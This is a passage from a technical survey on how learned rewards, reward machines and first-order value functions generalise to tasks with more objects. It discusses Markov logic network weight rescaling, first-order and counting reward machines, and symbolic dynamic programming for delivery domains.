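*Domain Aware Markov Logic Networks* (Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2018) proposes correcting a formula's weight by dividing it by the largest number of connections that any of its atoms has. An atom's connections are the ground versions of the formula in which any one ground version of the atom appears. In the complaint example, Complains appears in n ground formulas and each Damaged(b) in one, so the divisor is n. A learned weight of 5 becomes 1 per box with five boxes and 0.1 with fifty. Twenty damaged boxes out of fifty then give log-odds of 2, and the probability of a complaint is again 0.88.

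Mittal and colleagues tested this on a standard artificial problem in which friends tend to have similar smoking habits. They trained on populations of 20 to 100 people and tested on populations of 50 to 1,000, revealing all the friendships and the smoking habits of half the people. On small populations, the rescaled networks did as well as ordinary ones. On large populations, accuracy dropped sharply for the ordinary networks and much less for the rescaled ones.

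However, the generated data suits this correction. The rules for friendship imply about 16 friends per person in a population of 100 and about 121 in a population of 1,000, so the number of influences on each person grows almost as fast as the divisor. If everyone had about 16 friends regardless of population size, dividing by the number of people would make the influence of friends shrink towards zero as the population grew.

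*Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic regression* (Weitkämper, 2021) shows that the correction can fix one prediction while ruining another. In the complaint example, a customer's silence is evidence that a box is intact. With five boxes, a given box is damaged with probability 0.27 if the customer does not complain. With fifty boxes and the rescaled weight, this rises to 0.48, so silence is almost no evidence either way. Weitkämper proves that for a formula of this shape, the probability of Damaged(b) tends to ½ as the number of boxes grows, whatever the original weight. The same limit holds without rescaling, so the correction does not fix this prediction.

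A formula with three atoms, P ∧ Q(x) ∧ R(x, y), shows overcorrection more clearly. If x and y each range over n objects, P appears in n² ground formulas, each Q(x) in n and each R(x, y) in one. Without rescaling, the probability of Q(x) tends to 1 as n grows. Dividing the weight w by n² limits the formula's total influence on Q(x) to at most w/n, so the probability tends to ½. Neither limit depends on the weight. Weitkämper considers other divisors, including the sum of the connection counts, which would overcorrect further, and their geometric mean, which would only slow the drift. No single divisor works for every atom in a formula if their connection counts grow at different rates.

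Weitkämper's alternative is a directed model, in which each formula influences only one atom. The formula's weight is divided by the number of objects that can influence that atom, so the original weight applies to the proportion of those objects that satisfy the formula. Weitkämper proves that the probabilities in these models converge, as objects are added, to limits that depend on the weights, and gives an algorithm for computing those limits.

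### What happens without rescaling

Koponen (2025), in *Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks*, points out that a rescaled network has a different limit from the original, and that it is unclear why the new limit should be the right one. Ordinary weights do not always lose their influence as objects are added. For networks with a single property and formulas without quantifiers, Koponen proves that the share of objects with the property settles near one of a finite set of values, which the formulas and weights determine. If every formula has only one variable, there is a single value. In the delivery model, it is 0.953, the probability that one box arrives.

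Formulas about pairs can lead a model to predict all-or-nothing outcomes. In one of Koponen's examples, a network adds a weight of 1 for each ordered pair of objects that either both have a property or both lack it. If the property is "delivered", the model's probability that either all the boxes arrive or none do is 0.93 for four boxes and 0.98 for five. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of boxes, so their combined weight soon outweighs the much larger number of mixed outcomes.

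Koponen also considers a weighted formula that discourages anyone in a network from having more than three friends. For a fixed number of people, an earlier theorem implies that the probability that everyone obeys this rule approaches 1 as the weight increases. But Koponen proves that for any fixed weight, the probability approaches 0 as people are added. A designer could therefore raise the weight until almost every network of the training size obeys the rule, and still find that almost no sufficiently large network does. Koponen suggests that this may happen because networks in which everyone obeys the rule become too small a fraction of all networks. The "all" reward fails at fifty boxes for the same reason.

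Tousinejad and Koponen (2026), in *Random coloured digraphs defined by a Markov logic network*, study networks with one property, one relation and formulas that use two variables. With ordinary weights, they find several kinds of limiting behaviour. Dividing the weights by n, the number of objects, leaves only one kind, whatever the original weights. This simplifies the theory, but the weights no longer matter in the limit, and rescaling was meant to preserve their influence.

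### How far the results apply to rewards

These theorems concern probabilities of states, not agents or rewards. They apply directly to maximum-entropy IRL only in cases like the independent boxes, where every combination of atoms is a possible outcome and exactly one plan leads to it. In most planning tasks, the actions rule out many combinations and different numbers of plans lead to the rest, so the limits may differ. Requiring rewards to be projective and correcting them with the divisors both extend the theorems by analogy.

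The analogy is weakest for an agent that maximises its reward. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number does not affect the agent's choices, as Amin and Singh point out, but doing the same to the weights of a Markov logic network changes the probabilities. If a designer divides the whole vase reward by n, the agent breaks the vase in the same situations as before. Only the ratios between weights affect its choices, so rescaling helps or harms only if it changes those ratios. The theorems also describe only limits, so they don't establish whether fifty objects are enough to be close to one.

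### Options for a learned reward

A designer can make each weight a function of the number of objects, n, but the right function depends on what should stay constant. In the derivation above, keeping the probability of a complete order at 0.78 requires a weight per box that grows roughly with the logarithm of n, from 3 to 5.3. Making the reward depend on the share of boxes delivered requires a weight proportional to 1/n, so no single function can do both.

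Weitkämper suggests that the meaning of a task can determine when to use proportions. The effectiveness of a student's teaching plausibly depends on the share of lessons that were good, whether the student attended school for nine years or twelve. Whether the student can read depends more on the number of good lessons, since enough of them will eventually suffice. Proportions are also appropriate when the training data are a random sample of a larger set, because sampling roughly preserves shares but not totals. If the five boxes in each recording are a random selection from an order of fifty, a reward based on the share is easier to carry over to the full order than one based on the total.

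Some tasks need both proportions and counts. In another of Weitkämper's examples, pollution in a lake depends on the proportion of its tributaries that are polluted and on the number of people who pollute it directly. A reward can also combine the two, but this causes the distortion in the vase example, where the share of boxes is weighed against the number of broken vases. Each added box changes the trade-off between the two terms, which the designer may not have intended.

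The agent can give some terms strict priority, for example by comparing plans on the number of broken vases first and considering deliveries only to break ties. This protects the heirloom however many boxes there are. No fixed penalty can do that, since 1,001 delivered boxes outweigh a penalty of 1,000. But the agent would also give up any number of deliveries to save one cheap vase. If every journey has some small chance of breaking a vase, and the agent minimises the expected number of broken vases first, it will make no deliveries at all.

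A penalty of n + 1 for breaking the vase is a compromise, because it outweighs all the boxes together when outcomes are certain but still allows small risks. How much risk it allows depends on the number of boxes in the order. To deliver one more box, the agent accepts an increase in the chance of breaking the vase of up to about 17 percentage points with five boxes (a penalty of 6), but less than 2 with fifty (a penalty of 51). An expert whose caution does not depend on the size of the order would disagree with at least one of these limits.

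In 2010, Jain, Barthels and Beetz proposed a method for Markov logic that learns weights from several databases of different sizes and then fits a curve through them, using functions that the designer chooses in advance. Mittal and colleagues object that these curves depend only on the number of objects, not on how many connections each atom has, and that the approach lacks a strong theoretical justification. In their tests, it was not well suited to the benchmark problems, even compared with ordinary Markov logic networks. The method is also limited because some formulas have no correct weight for the curve to pass through, as Jaeger and Schulte's counterexample shows.

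For rewards, the data also have to include cases where the expert gives something up. If a haulier spares the vase with five, ten and twenty boxes, we learn only that she values it above the most she could have gained by breaking it, which is at most twenty boxes. Suppose that with forty boxes, she takes the shortcut that breaks the vase when it delivers fifteen more boxes, but not when it delivers twelve more. She then values the vase at between twelve and fifteen boxes. If the range is the same with eighty boxes, a count with a fixed penalty fits her choices. If it doubles to between twenty-four and thirty, the average fits them. To provide this evidence, the haulier has to break some vases, or at least answer questions about when she would.

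## Quantified tasks that unfold over time

Most of the rewards so far score a state regardless of how the agent reached it, although MEIP's rank correlation depends on the order of a plan's states. Success in many tasks depends on what the agent has already done. For example, a robot on a grid of coloured checkpoints might have to visit all the yellow checkpoints, then any blue one, then the goal. If the state records only the robot's position, it is the same at the goal whether or not the robot has visited the checkpoints. The reward should be 1 if the robot completed the earlier steps in order and 0 if it didn't, so the reward needs some memory of the robot's path.

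### Reward machines

A reward machine is a small automaton that provides this memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, define one as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, P, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of machine states, with initial state u₀ and terminal states F.
- P is a set of propositions, such as "the robot is on checkpoint 4".
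- δᵤ(u, ω) is the next machine state, where u is the present one and ω is the set of propositions that are now true.
- δᵣ(u, ω) is the reward for that step.

A separate labelling function computes ω from the state of the environment. After each action, the machine reads the new ω, moves to its next state and outputs a reward. The machine state records the robot's progress on the task, so the reward is Markovian over pairs of an environment state and a machine state. As *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) notes, standard algorithms such as Q-learning therefore work on these pairs.

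In an ordinary, or propositional, reward machine, the conditions name particular checkpoints. Suppose checkpoints 0 and 1 are yellow, and 4 and 5 are blue. The machine needs a state for each set of yellow checkpoints the robot may have visited: none, only 0, only 1, or both. It also needs an accepting state and a state for having visited a blue checkpoint after both yellow ones, which makes six states. Four edges cover the two orders of visiting the yellow checkpoints, two cover the blue checkpoints, and one leads to acceptance at the goal. With n yellow checkpoints and two blue ones, there are 2ⁿ + 2 states and n·2ⁿ⁻¹ + 3 edges, not counting loops from a state to itself.

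| Yellow checkpoints | Machine states | Edges | Orders of visiting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 18 | 35 | 24 |
| 6 | 66 | 195 | 720 |

The machine for two yellow checkpoints is also useless in a grid with a third, because the third checkpoint doesn't appear on any of its edges, just as the ground reward had no weight for box4.

### Edges with quantifiers

Ardon, Parac and colleagues (2025), in *FORM*, put quantified conditions on the edges. Their first-order reward machine for the same task has four states and three edges, however many checkpoints there are:

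u₀ → (all yellow) → u₁ → (some blue) → u₂ → (goal) → accept

The robot stands on one checkpoint at a time, so no single observation can satisfy "all yellow". The machine therefore keeps a buffer, which is a list of the observations since it entered its present state. At each step, it does the following:

1. It adds the latest observation to the buffer.
2. It tests the conditions on the edges that leave its present state.
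3. If a condition holds, it follows that edge and empties the buffer. Otherwise it stays where it is.

A condition that uses "some", names a checkpoint or refers to the goal depends only on the latest observation. "All yellow" holds if every yellow checkpoint appears anywhere in the buffer, in any order and any number of times. The table shows one path through the machine.

| Step | Robot is on | Condition tested | Holds? | Machine state afterwards |
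|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yellow 0 | all yellow | no | u₀ |
| 2 | blue 4 | all yellow | no | u₀ |
| 3 | yellow 1 | all yellow | yes | u₁, buffer emptied |
| 4 | an empty cell | some blue | no | u₁ |
| 5 | blue 4 | some blue | yes | u₂, buffer emptied |
| 6 | goal | goal | yes | accept, with reward 1 |

The visit to blue 4 in step 2 doesn't count towards the second part of the task because the machine was still in u₀. The robot has to go back to a blue checkpoint after visiting both yellow ones.

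Ardon and colleagues write "all yellow" as ∀X yellow(X), which in ordinary first-order logic means that every object is yellow. In their machine, it means that the robot has visited every yellow checkpoint since the machine entered its current state, so the predicate "yellow" both identifies the class and records visits to its members.

### Learning the machine from traces

The learning program receives traces, the sequences of observations from the robot's own episodes. The environment marks each trace as a goal trace if the robot completed the task, and as incomplete otherwise. The traces therefore include failures, which expert demonstrations usually lack. For example, if the robot visits only one of two yellow checkpoints and then the goal, the trace is marked incomplete, which rules out "some yellow" as the first condition.

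Ardon and colleagues use inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. Their program, ILASP, can choose rules of two kinds. One kind creates an edge between two machine states, and the other gives an edge a condition. A condition can require a named object, some member of a class or all its members, or the negation of any of these. Learning then proceeds in a loop:

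1. The first machine has an initial state and no edges, so the robot acts at random.
2. When the robot first completes the task, ILASP looks for the smallest set of rules that accepts every goal trace and no incomplete one.
3. The robot trains with the resulting machine. If the machine rejects a goal trace or accepts an incomplete one, ILASP adds that trace to its examples and searches again.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, who developed the propositional version of this method, proved in 2021 that the loop finds the right machine after finitely many such counterexamples if the candidate rules can express it. The loop cannot start until the agent completes the task once by moving randomly, which takes longer when there are more checkpoints to visit.

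Quantifiers reduce the number of candidate rules. Let m be the number of machine states, including an accepting and a rejecting one, and let k be the maximum number of edges from one state to another. There are (m − 2)(m − 1)k possible edges. With p propositions, each edge has 2p propositional conditions, and c classes add another 4c quantified ones. For the task above, in a grid with six colours and two checkpoints of each, the propositional learner has 1,560 candidate rules and the first-order learner has 600. Adding two yellow checkpoints raises these numbers to 18,360 and 648. A machine combines several rules, so the number of possible machines grows much faster than the number of rules.

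The preference for few rules also explains why ILASP chooses "all yellow" over a list of names. But when there are only two yellow checkpoints, "visit all the yellow checkpoints" and "visit any two different yellow checkpoints" produce the same goal traces. The same ambiguity made "unstack" fail. Here the program learns "all yellow", because a first-order reward machine can express "two different" only by naming checkpoints. Two "some yellow" edges in a row would accept two visits to the same checkpoint. If the task is to visit any two, "all yellow" is wrong in a grid with four yellow checkpoints.

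The published definition of "all" differs from the published ILASP code. By the definition, "all yellow" stays true until the machine changes state, so a single edge with the condition "all yellow and goal" would suffice for the task "all yellow, then goal". In the code, "all yellow" is true only at the step that completes the set, when the robot is on a yellow checkpoint and not at the goal. The single edge would need fewer rules, but the learned machine has two edges, which suggests the machine was learned with the code's version. An edge with only the condition "all yellow" works the same under both versions.

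### Three tasks

Ardon and colleagues tested their method on three tasks in the grid. They limited each ILASP search to one hour and repeated each experiment with 12 random seeds. The times below are for the search that found the correct machine.

| Task | Propositional machine | First-order machine |
|---|---|---|
| All yellow, then the goal | 16.3 s | 1.0 s |
| Any green except number 12, then the goal, never touching lava | 0.6 s | 0.5 s |
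| Any blue, then all yellow, then number 7, then the goal | timed out | 12.8 s |

There were four baselines:

- proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without memory
- PPO with a recurrent network, which can remember earlier observations
- a handwritten first-order machine
- Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' program, which learns propositional machines

In every method with a machine, each machine state had its own policy, and the policies used in an episode shared that episode's reward equally.

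In the first task, PPO without memory failed, and recurrent PPO soon reached a high but suboptimal reward. Both learning programs found a correct machine and an optimal policy. The first-order version converged much faster because its machine has fewer states and so needs fewer policies. It was almost as fast as learning with the handwritten machine.

The second task contains no "all", so the two learned machines have the same number of states, and the two methods performed about equally well. In the third task, the correct propositional machine has seven states and eight edges, only two more states and four more edges than the first-order one. ILASP still failed to find it in an hour, while the first-order version performed as well as the handwritten machine. The advantage therefore seems to come mainly from "all", and it is already large with two yellow checkpoints. All three tasks use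 the same small grid, and Krug and Neider (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* that there is no evidence yet from larger or continuous environments.

### From two checkpoints to four and six

Ardon and colleagues then reused the machine and policies from the first task, which had two yellow checkpoints, in grids with four and six. They kept the machine and the policy for reaching the goal, and retrained the "visit all" policy starting from its old weights. The robot learned an optimal policy in far fewer training rounds than when it started from scratch.

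Retraining both policies from the old weights still gave a considerable speed-up with four checkpoints, but only a marginal one with six. A version with one policy for all machine states failed in the new grids, so a reward can transfer to a larger task even when a policy does not.

These results show that the learned machine is correct for up to three times as many yellow checkpoints as in training. How much time the machine itself saves is unclear, because the runs from scratch had to learn both the machine and the policies. Ardon and colleagues do not report a run with the old machine and untrained policies, which would separate the effect of reusing the machine from that of reusing the policies.

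### Which objects "all" covers

"All yellow" covers only the yellow checkpoints named in the language. During learning, the program collects these names from the traces. In the first task, one goal trace is enough to collect them all, because the robot must visit every yellow checkpoint to complete the task. But in a new grid, the machine needs a new list of names.

Suppose the new grid has four yellow checkpoints but the list has only three, because the fourth is behind a wall. After the third visit, the machine moves on to its next state and gives a reward of 1 at the goal, although the task is unfinished. If the environment also provides the true reward, comparing the two exposes the mistake, but otherwise the robot learns to ignore the fourth checkpoint. The opposite mistake, listing a checkpoint that doesn't exist, keeps the machine in its first state forever.

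"Some blue" is less sensitive to such errors because the labelling function only has to detect a blue checkpoint when the robot is on it. A haulier with a complete list of boxes can use "all" safely, but a robot exploring an unfamiliar building cannot tell from its visits alone whether it has found everything.

Quantifiers in this language also apply only to single atoms. A formula can combine quantified atoms with "and", "or" and "not", but it cannot nest quantifiers, so it cannot express "There is one depot that holds every product" without naming the depots or products. "Every yellow checkpoint that is next to a wall" needs a new predicate for that class, because a quantifier cannot range over the intersection of two classes.

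The agent's state also grows with the number of objects. The policy for "visit all" needs a record of which yellow checkpoints the robot has visited, so Ardon and colleagues add one bit per yellow checkpoint to its input. Two checkpoints give 4 combinations of bits, six give 64 and fifty give about 10¹⁵. The policy's state space therefore grows exponentially, as the propositional machine does, although a neural network does not have to list the combinations.

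Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, object that a single "all" state gives the agent no guidance on the order in which to visit the checkpoints. Ardon and colleagues give the robot a bonus when the machine moves closer to its accepting state, but the first-order machine does so only when the robot reaches the last yellow checkpoint, whereas a propositional machine changes state at every new checkpoint.

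Levina and colleagues instead train one policy per subtask and keep a table of estimated costs for choosing the next subtask. In their tests, a robot collected boxes one at a time on a 10 × 10 grid. Their method found an optimal policy for eight boxes, while ordinary reward machines ran out of memory with more than five. However, each policy is specific to one box, so a ninth box needs a new policy.

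### Counters and arithmetic

First-order reward machines have quantifiers but no numbers. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to a reward machine. An edge can raise or lower a counter, and its condition can test whether the counter is zero. In one example, the agent must visit A some number of times, then B, then C as many times as it visited A. The counter goes up at each A and down at each C, and the machine accepts when the counter returns to zero. This machine needs only two states and an accepting state for any number of visits, while an ordinary reward machine needs more states for every additional visit.

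Counters can also express proportions, such as the dispatcher's earlier requirement that at least four fifths of the boxes be delivered. The counter can go up by 4 for every box ordered and down by 5, one unit at a time, for every box delivered, with the machine accepting when the counter reaches zero. For five boxes, the counter starts at 20 and reaches zero at the fourth delivery. For fifty, it starts at 200 and reaches zero at the fortieth.

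These counters record events rather than objects, so if the robot visits the same yellow checkpoint twice, the counter changes twice. Counting works well for boxes that disappear when the robot collects them, but not for checkpoints that stay in place. To express "all", the machine must first count how many objects there are. The designer also has to supply the machine, whereas Ardon and colleagues' program learns one.

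The counter values become part of the agent's state. With n boxes, one counter takes at most n + 1 values, far fewer than the 2ⁿ combinations of bits. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) argues that large counter values can still slow learning considerably. Its method uses a stack, a list in which only the latest entry is directly accessible, and lets the policy see only the top few entries. If the stack holds one identical entry for each remaining parcel, a policy that sees only the top entry receives information about whether any parcel is left, but not how many. The policy has the same number of inputs for five parcels as for fifty, but it works only if the best action doesn't depend on how many are left.

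Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines use linear inequalities on the numbers in the environment's state as conditions, such as x ≥ 2 and x < 3 for the robot's position, and have no labelling function. A solver finds the machine with the fewest states that reproduces the observed rewards, and can work out the limits of each interval. With first-order reward machines, the designer has to define such intervals in advance.

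If the environment's state includes the number of boxes n and the number delivered d, a symbolic machine can express "at least four fifths" as 5d ≥ 4n. The learning program in Krug and Neider's experiments could not find this condition, because it compared each variable only with constants. A symbolic machine also has no quantifiers, so if the state lists a position for every box, a condition written for the positions of five boxes doesn't cover a sixth box.

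| Condition | First-order reward machine | Counting reward automaton | Symbolic reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member of a class | yes, for the members it can name | yes, after counting the members | yes, if the state includes the number remaining |
| At least four different members | only by naming them | yes, if each member triggers one event | yes, if the state includes the count |
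| At least four fifths of the members | only by naming them | yes | yes, if the state includes both counts |
| Learned from experience in the experiments | yes | no | yes, with comparisons to constants |

Krug and Neider tested their program on tasks with a fixed sequence of places to reach, in an office grid and in a game where a car drives between two hills. Neither test varied the number of objects. In a delivery task, whether the learned condition stays correct for other numbers of boxes would depend on which count the state includes. If every training instance has five boxes and the state includes the number delivered, the program can learn "more than four delivered", which would be true after only five of fifty boxes had been delivered. If the state instead includes the number still to deliver, the program can learn "fewer than one remaining", which is correct for any number of boxes.

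## Reward, value function and policy: which of them carries over to larger tasks

When Ardon and colleagues raised the number of yellow checkpoints from two to six, their learned reward machine stayed correct, but a single policy trained for the whole task failed. An agent can carry the reward, the value function that follows from it, or the policy from a small task to a larger one. All three can be written as programs with classes and quantifiers, so all three can apply to tasks of any size. They differ in how much they have to contain, because a reward only needs to describe success, while a value function also depends on how long success takes from each state, and a policy depends on which action leads there.

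### A short reward with an endless value function

In *Practical Solution Techniques for First-order MDPs*, Sanner and Boutilier (2008) solve the delivery task in which the agent receives a reward of 10 at every step when some box is in Paris. With γ = 0.9, the optimal value function has six cases, each of which applies only if none of the earlier cases does.

| State | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|
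| Some box is in Paris | do nothing | 100 |
| Some box is on a truck in Paris | unload it | 89 |
| Some box is on a truck elsewhere | drive that truck to Paris | 80 |
| Some box is in a city with a truck | load it | 71 |
| There is a box in one city and a truck in another | drive the truck to the box | 64 |
| Anything else | do nothing | 0 |

The values follow from the Bellman equation, although Sanner and Boutilier print slightly higher ones for the fourth and fifth rows (72.0 and 64.7). The same six cases apply whether there are three boxes or three thousand, because the agent needs only one box.

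Now suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 once, when every box is at its destination. Suppose also that every undelivered box is on a truck in the right city and that unloading always succeeds, so each of these boxes takes exactly one action to deliver.

| Missing boxes | Value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.729 |

Each additional missing box multiplies the value by 0.9. With n boxes there are n + 1 different values, so a list of cases covering every n would be infinite, even though the reward is a one-line formula. In most tasks the list grows faster, because a missing box can also be on a truck in the wrong city, or in a city with or without a truck, and each combination can have its own value.

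A richer language removes part of the problem, since the expression 0.9ᵐ, where m is the number of missing boxes, covers the whole table and every longer one. But it is correct only if the number of missing boxes determines how many actions remain. Suppose two boxes are bound for Paris, the truck is in London and all actions succeed. The agent needs five actions if both boxes are in London, which gives a value of 0.59, but six if one of them is in Lyon, which gives 0.53. A formula for every size would have to account for the best route through all the cities where boxes are waiting.

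Existential rewards can also have value functions with infinitely many cases. If trucks can use only certain roads, the value of "some box is in Paris" depends on how many roads away the truck is, and that number has no limit when the road map is unknown. Sanner and Boutilier infer from their examples two conditions for a finite list of cases: the reward uses existential quantifiers, and the task contains no unlimited chains like this one.

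### Solving every instance at once

The six-case table is the result of symbolic dynamic programming, a method that Boutilier, Reiter and Price introduced in 2001. It works on a first-order MDP, a single description of all the instances of a domain in which the reward, the probabilities and the effects of actions are formulas with variables. The method is a form of value iteration, which starts with the reward as a first estimate of the value function and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly. Ordinary value iteration updates a number for every state. The symbolic version updates a list of formulas, each with a number attached, in four steps:

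1. For each action and each formula, the program works out what must be true before the action for the formula to be true afterwards. This is called regression. For example, some box is in Paris after a successful unload(b, t) if one was there already, or if b was on t and t was in Paris.
2. It multiplies the values by the probabilities and by γ, and adds the current reward.
3. It puts "there are a box b and a truck t such that" in front of each formula, so that one case covers every choice of box and truck.
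4. It merges the lists for all the actions, sorts them by value, and restricts each case to the states that no better case covers.

In the Paris example, the first estimate is 10 if some box is in Paris and 0 otherwise. After one round it is 19 if some box is in Paris, 8.1 if some box is on a truck in Paris, and 0 otherwise. The next round adds a case for boxes on trucks elsewhere. Eventually no new cases appear and only the numbers change. Sanner and Boutilier's program took 15.7 seconds to finish. If the program stops once no value changes by more than ε(1 − γ)/(2γ) in a round, the result is within ε of the optimum in every instance, whatever its size. With the reward for "every box", however, each round adds at least one case.

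In *Exploiting First-Order Regression in Inductive Policy Selection*, Gretton and Thiébaux (2004) keep the regression step and replace the other steps with learning. Their program regresses the formulas in the reward to get candidate conditions. It then uses these conditions to build a decision tree that reproduces the optimal values and actions of small instances. They tested it with two objectives on a delivery domain in which every action succeeds.

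For "some package is in Sydney", the program took 0.2 seconds to learn a policy from 56 solved states of small instances, and that policy was optimal for any number of packages. For "all packages are in Sydney", the same amount of data produced a policy that covered only states with the eight highest values. Larger training instances did not clearly help. With 4,536 states, the policies covered between five and nine values by the time Gretton and Thiébaux stopped the program, in one case after almost five hours.

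Such a policy applies to an instance with fifty packages only when the agent is within a few actions of completing the delivery. The tree has no case for the start of the task, because no training state was that far from the goal.

### Solving for one box and adding up

Sanner and Boutilier split up universal rewards such as "every box is at its destination". Their program first solves the task for a single generic box b* with a generic destination c*. This objective has no universal quantifier, so its value function has about as many cases as the Paris table. The program then uses this value function to compute the action values Q(s, a) for the generic box.

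When the actual instance arrives, the program substitutes each undelivered box and its destination for b* and c*. With n undelivered boxes, it scores each possible action by

Q(s, a) = (1/n) Σⱼ Qⱼ(s, a),

where Qⱼ is the action value for box j, and it takes the action with the highest score. The expensive part happens once, before anyone knows how many boxes there will be. The cheap part, the sum, grows with the instance.

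Each Qⱼ is calculated as if the agent will attend only to box j from then on. This is harmless when moving one box doesn't interfere with moving another, but the sum can be misleading when the boxes need the same limited resource. Suppose a truck in London has fuel for one journey to Paris. Several boxes are on board, one more is beside the truck, and all of them are bound for Paris. Every action succeeds, γ = 0.9, and each box is worth 1 on arrival. If the truck leaves now, each box on board can arrive after two actions and is worth 0.81, but the last box can never arrive. If the agent loads the last box first, every box needs three actions and is worth 0.729. The table omits the factor 1/n, which does not affect the choice.

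| Boxes on board | Sum if the truck leaves now | Sum if the agent loads the last box | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.05 | 4.37 | load |
| 9 | 7.29 | 7.29 | tie |
| 10 | 8.10 | 8.02 | leave |
| 50 | 40.50 | 37.18 | leave |

With five boxes on board, the agent makes the right choice. With ten, it saves one step per box but abandons the eleventh box, so it never earns the reward for a complete delivery. Testing the method only on small orders would not reveal this mistake. If the truck could refuel, the agent would still complete the delivery, but in 15 actions instead of 13.

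Sanner and Boutilier acknowledge that the decomposition is heuristic and has no performance guarantee. They had already tested it in *Practical Linear Value-approximation Techniques for First-order MDPs* (2006) on problems from a 2004 planning competition. In that paper, their program approximates the generic value function by a weighted sum of first-order conditions, which it obtains by regressing the reward up to seven times. The table compares the program's average total reward over 100 runs with that of two competition entries on delivery problems with ten cities.

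| Boxes | Sum over generic boxes | Planner with handwritten control knowledge | Planner that assumes certain outcomes and replans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 433 | 438 | 425 |
| 10 | 366 | 376 | 346 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 279 |

In the blocks world, the same method stayed within three points of the best planner in problems with 5, 11, 15, 18 and 21 blocks. Sanner and Boutilier suspect that the method failed with 15 boxes because the problem required looking eight steps ahead, one more than their conditions covered. They could not check this, because an eighth round of regression needed too much memory. If they are right, the obstacle was not the number of boxes but that some box was too many steps from its destination for the generic solution to detect any progress.

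### Rewards that are sums or averages from the start

A reward that is already a sum over objects does not need to be split, but the language must be able to express sums. Sanner and Boutilier (2007), in *Approximate Solution Techniques for Factored First-order MDPs*, consider an administrator who can reboot one computer in a network at each step. The reward is the number of computers that are running. Writing it as a list of cases would require a separate entry for every possible number, so they add a symbol for "the sum over all computers" to the language and show how to carry it through the Bellman equation. In their experiments, the computation needed for an approximate solution grew only as a power of the logarithm of the number of computers.

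Joshi and colleagues prove a guarantee for a similar case, the truck that restocks shops. Between the agent's actions, a customer arrives at each shop with probability 0.4 and empties it if it has stock. With n shops there are 2ⁿ combinations of arrivals, too many to treat separately. Their algorithm picks one generic shop, works out how its customer affects that shop's contribution to the value, and restores the average over all shops. It then uses symbolic dynamic programming to handle the truck's actions.

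The result is a sequence of estimates V₀, V₁, V₂ and so on, which satisfies

Vᵢ ≤ Vᵢ₊₁ ≤ V*

in every state of every instance, where V* is the optimal value function. The estimates never fall from one round to the next and never exceed the optimum. An agent that chooses its actions by Vᵢ is also certain to earn at least Vᵢ on average, so the estimate doubles as a minimum for the agent's performance at any size. The proof needs these conditions:

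- Each object has its own outside event, and the events do not interfere with each other.
- An event changes only properties of its own object, such as whether a shop is empty.
- No action of the agent has such a property as a precondition.
- The reward is never negative, and it is an average over one class, possibly with a maximum over other variables in front. The changing property appears in it only for the objects in the average.

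A rule that a truck may unload only at empty shops violates the third condition. A reward for "all shops are stocked" violates the fourth, because "all" takes a minimum over the shops, not an average. The guarantee therefore does not cover this kind of reward, which causes the most trouble.

The minimum can also greatly underestimate what a good agent could earn. Joshi and colleagues relate it to the best straight-line plan, a sequence of actions the agent fixes in advance and follows whatever the customers do. If the agent has only one type of action and that action always succeeds, the minimum equals the value of this plan. Otherwise it lies between that value and the optimum.

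In tests on the simple shop problem, the lifted policy did as well as the optimal one wherever the two could be compared. Two planners that write out every shop separately failed beyond eight and nine shops, while the lifted program's planning time did not depend on the number of shops. A harder version, with three stock levels and two rates of demand, breaks the third condition. There the lifted policy was slightly but significantly worse than the policies of the other planners, which could handle only four and five shops. The lifted program also simplified its formulas by checking them on all the states with two shops, which is exact for two shops but only approximate for more.

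### Giving up the best plan

Much of the difficulty with "every box" comes from asking for optimal values. An agent that only has to finish, by a reasonable route, can often use a much shorter function. Francès, Corrêa and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Potential Heuristics for Classical Planning*, look for functions of the form

h(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₖfₖ(s),

where each feature f is the size of a concept or a distance between two concepts, and lower values are better. They require two properties. In any state from which the goal is still reachable, some action must lower h by at least 1, unless the agent is already at the goal. And no action that lowers h may lead from such a state to a dead end. An agent with such a function can always take the action that lowers h most and never has to backtrack. Since the weights are fixed and no feature exceeds the number of objects, the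 length of its plan grows at most in proportion to that number.

Their value function for Logistics, a delivery domain with trucks inside cities and planes between them, divides a package's journey into twelve stages. A package in a truck at its destination counts 1, and a package waiting in the wrong city, away from the airport and without a truck, counts 12. The value of a state is the sum over all undelivered packages. Some action always moves at least one package to a lower stage and none to a higher one, so the sum can always fall. Twelve stages and twelve weights are enough for any number of packages, whereas a list of optimal values would be endless. However, the agent may take longer than necessary.

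A fixed weight can still fail in a larger instance. In the VisitAll domain, an agent has to visit every place on a map, and the function is

h = k × (number of unvisited places) + (distance to the nearest unvisited place).

The value function works on every map where no two places are more than k steps apart, but can fail on others. If k = 3 and two places remain, one next to the agent and the other five steps beyond it, the value is 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. Visiting the nearer place raises the value to 3 × 1 + 5 = 8, so the function discourages a step that every solution needs. Francès and colleagues suggest replacing k with the number of places on the map, which makes the function work on all maps but requires a feature that multiplies the sizes of two concepts.

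Francès and colleagues wrote functions by hand for five domains (Spanner, Gripper, the blocks world, VisitAll and Logistics) and proved that each has both required properties, though for VisitAll the proof covers only maps of limited diameter. A program can also learn such functions. It takes all the reachable states of a few small instances and finds weights that give the function both properties in those states, using the simplest possible features. This doesn't guarantee that the function works on other instances, so its correctness at every size needs a separate argument. They report that the functions learned in a number of standard domains generalise to all instances.

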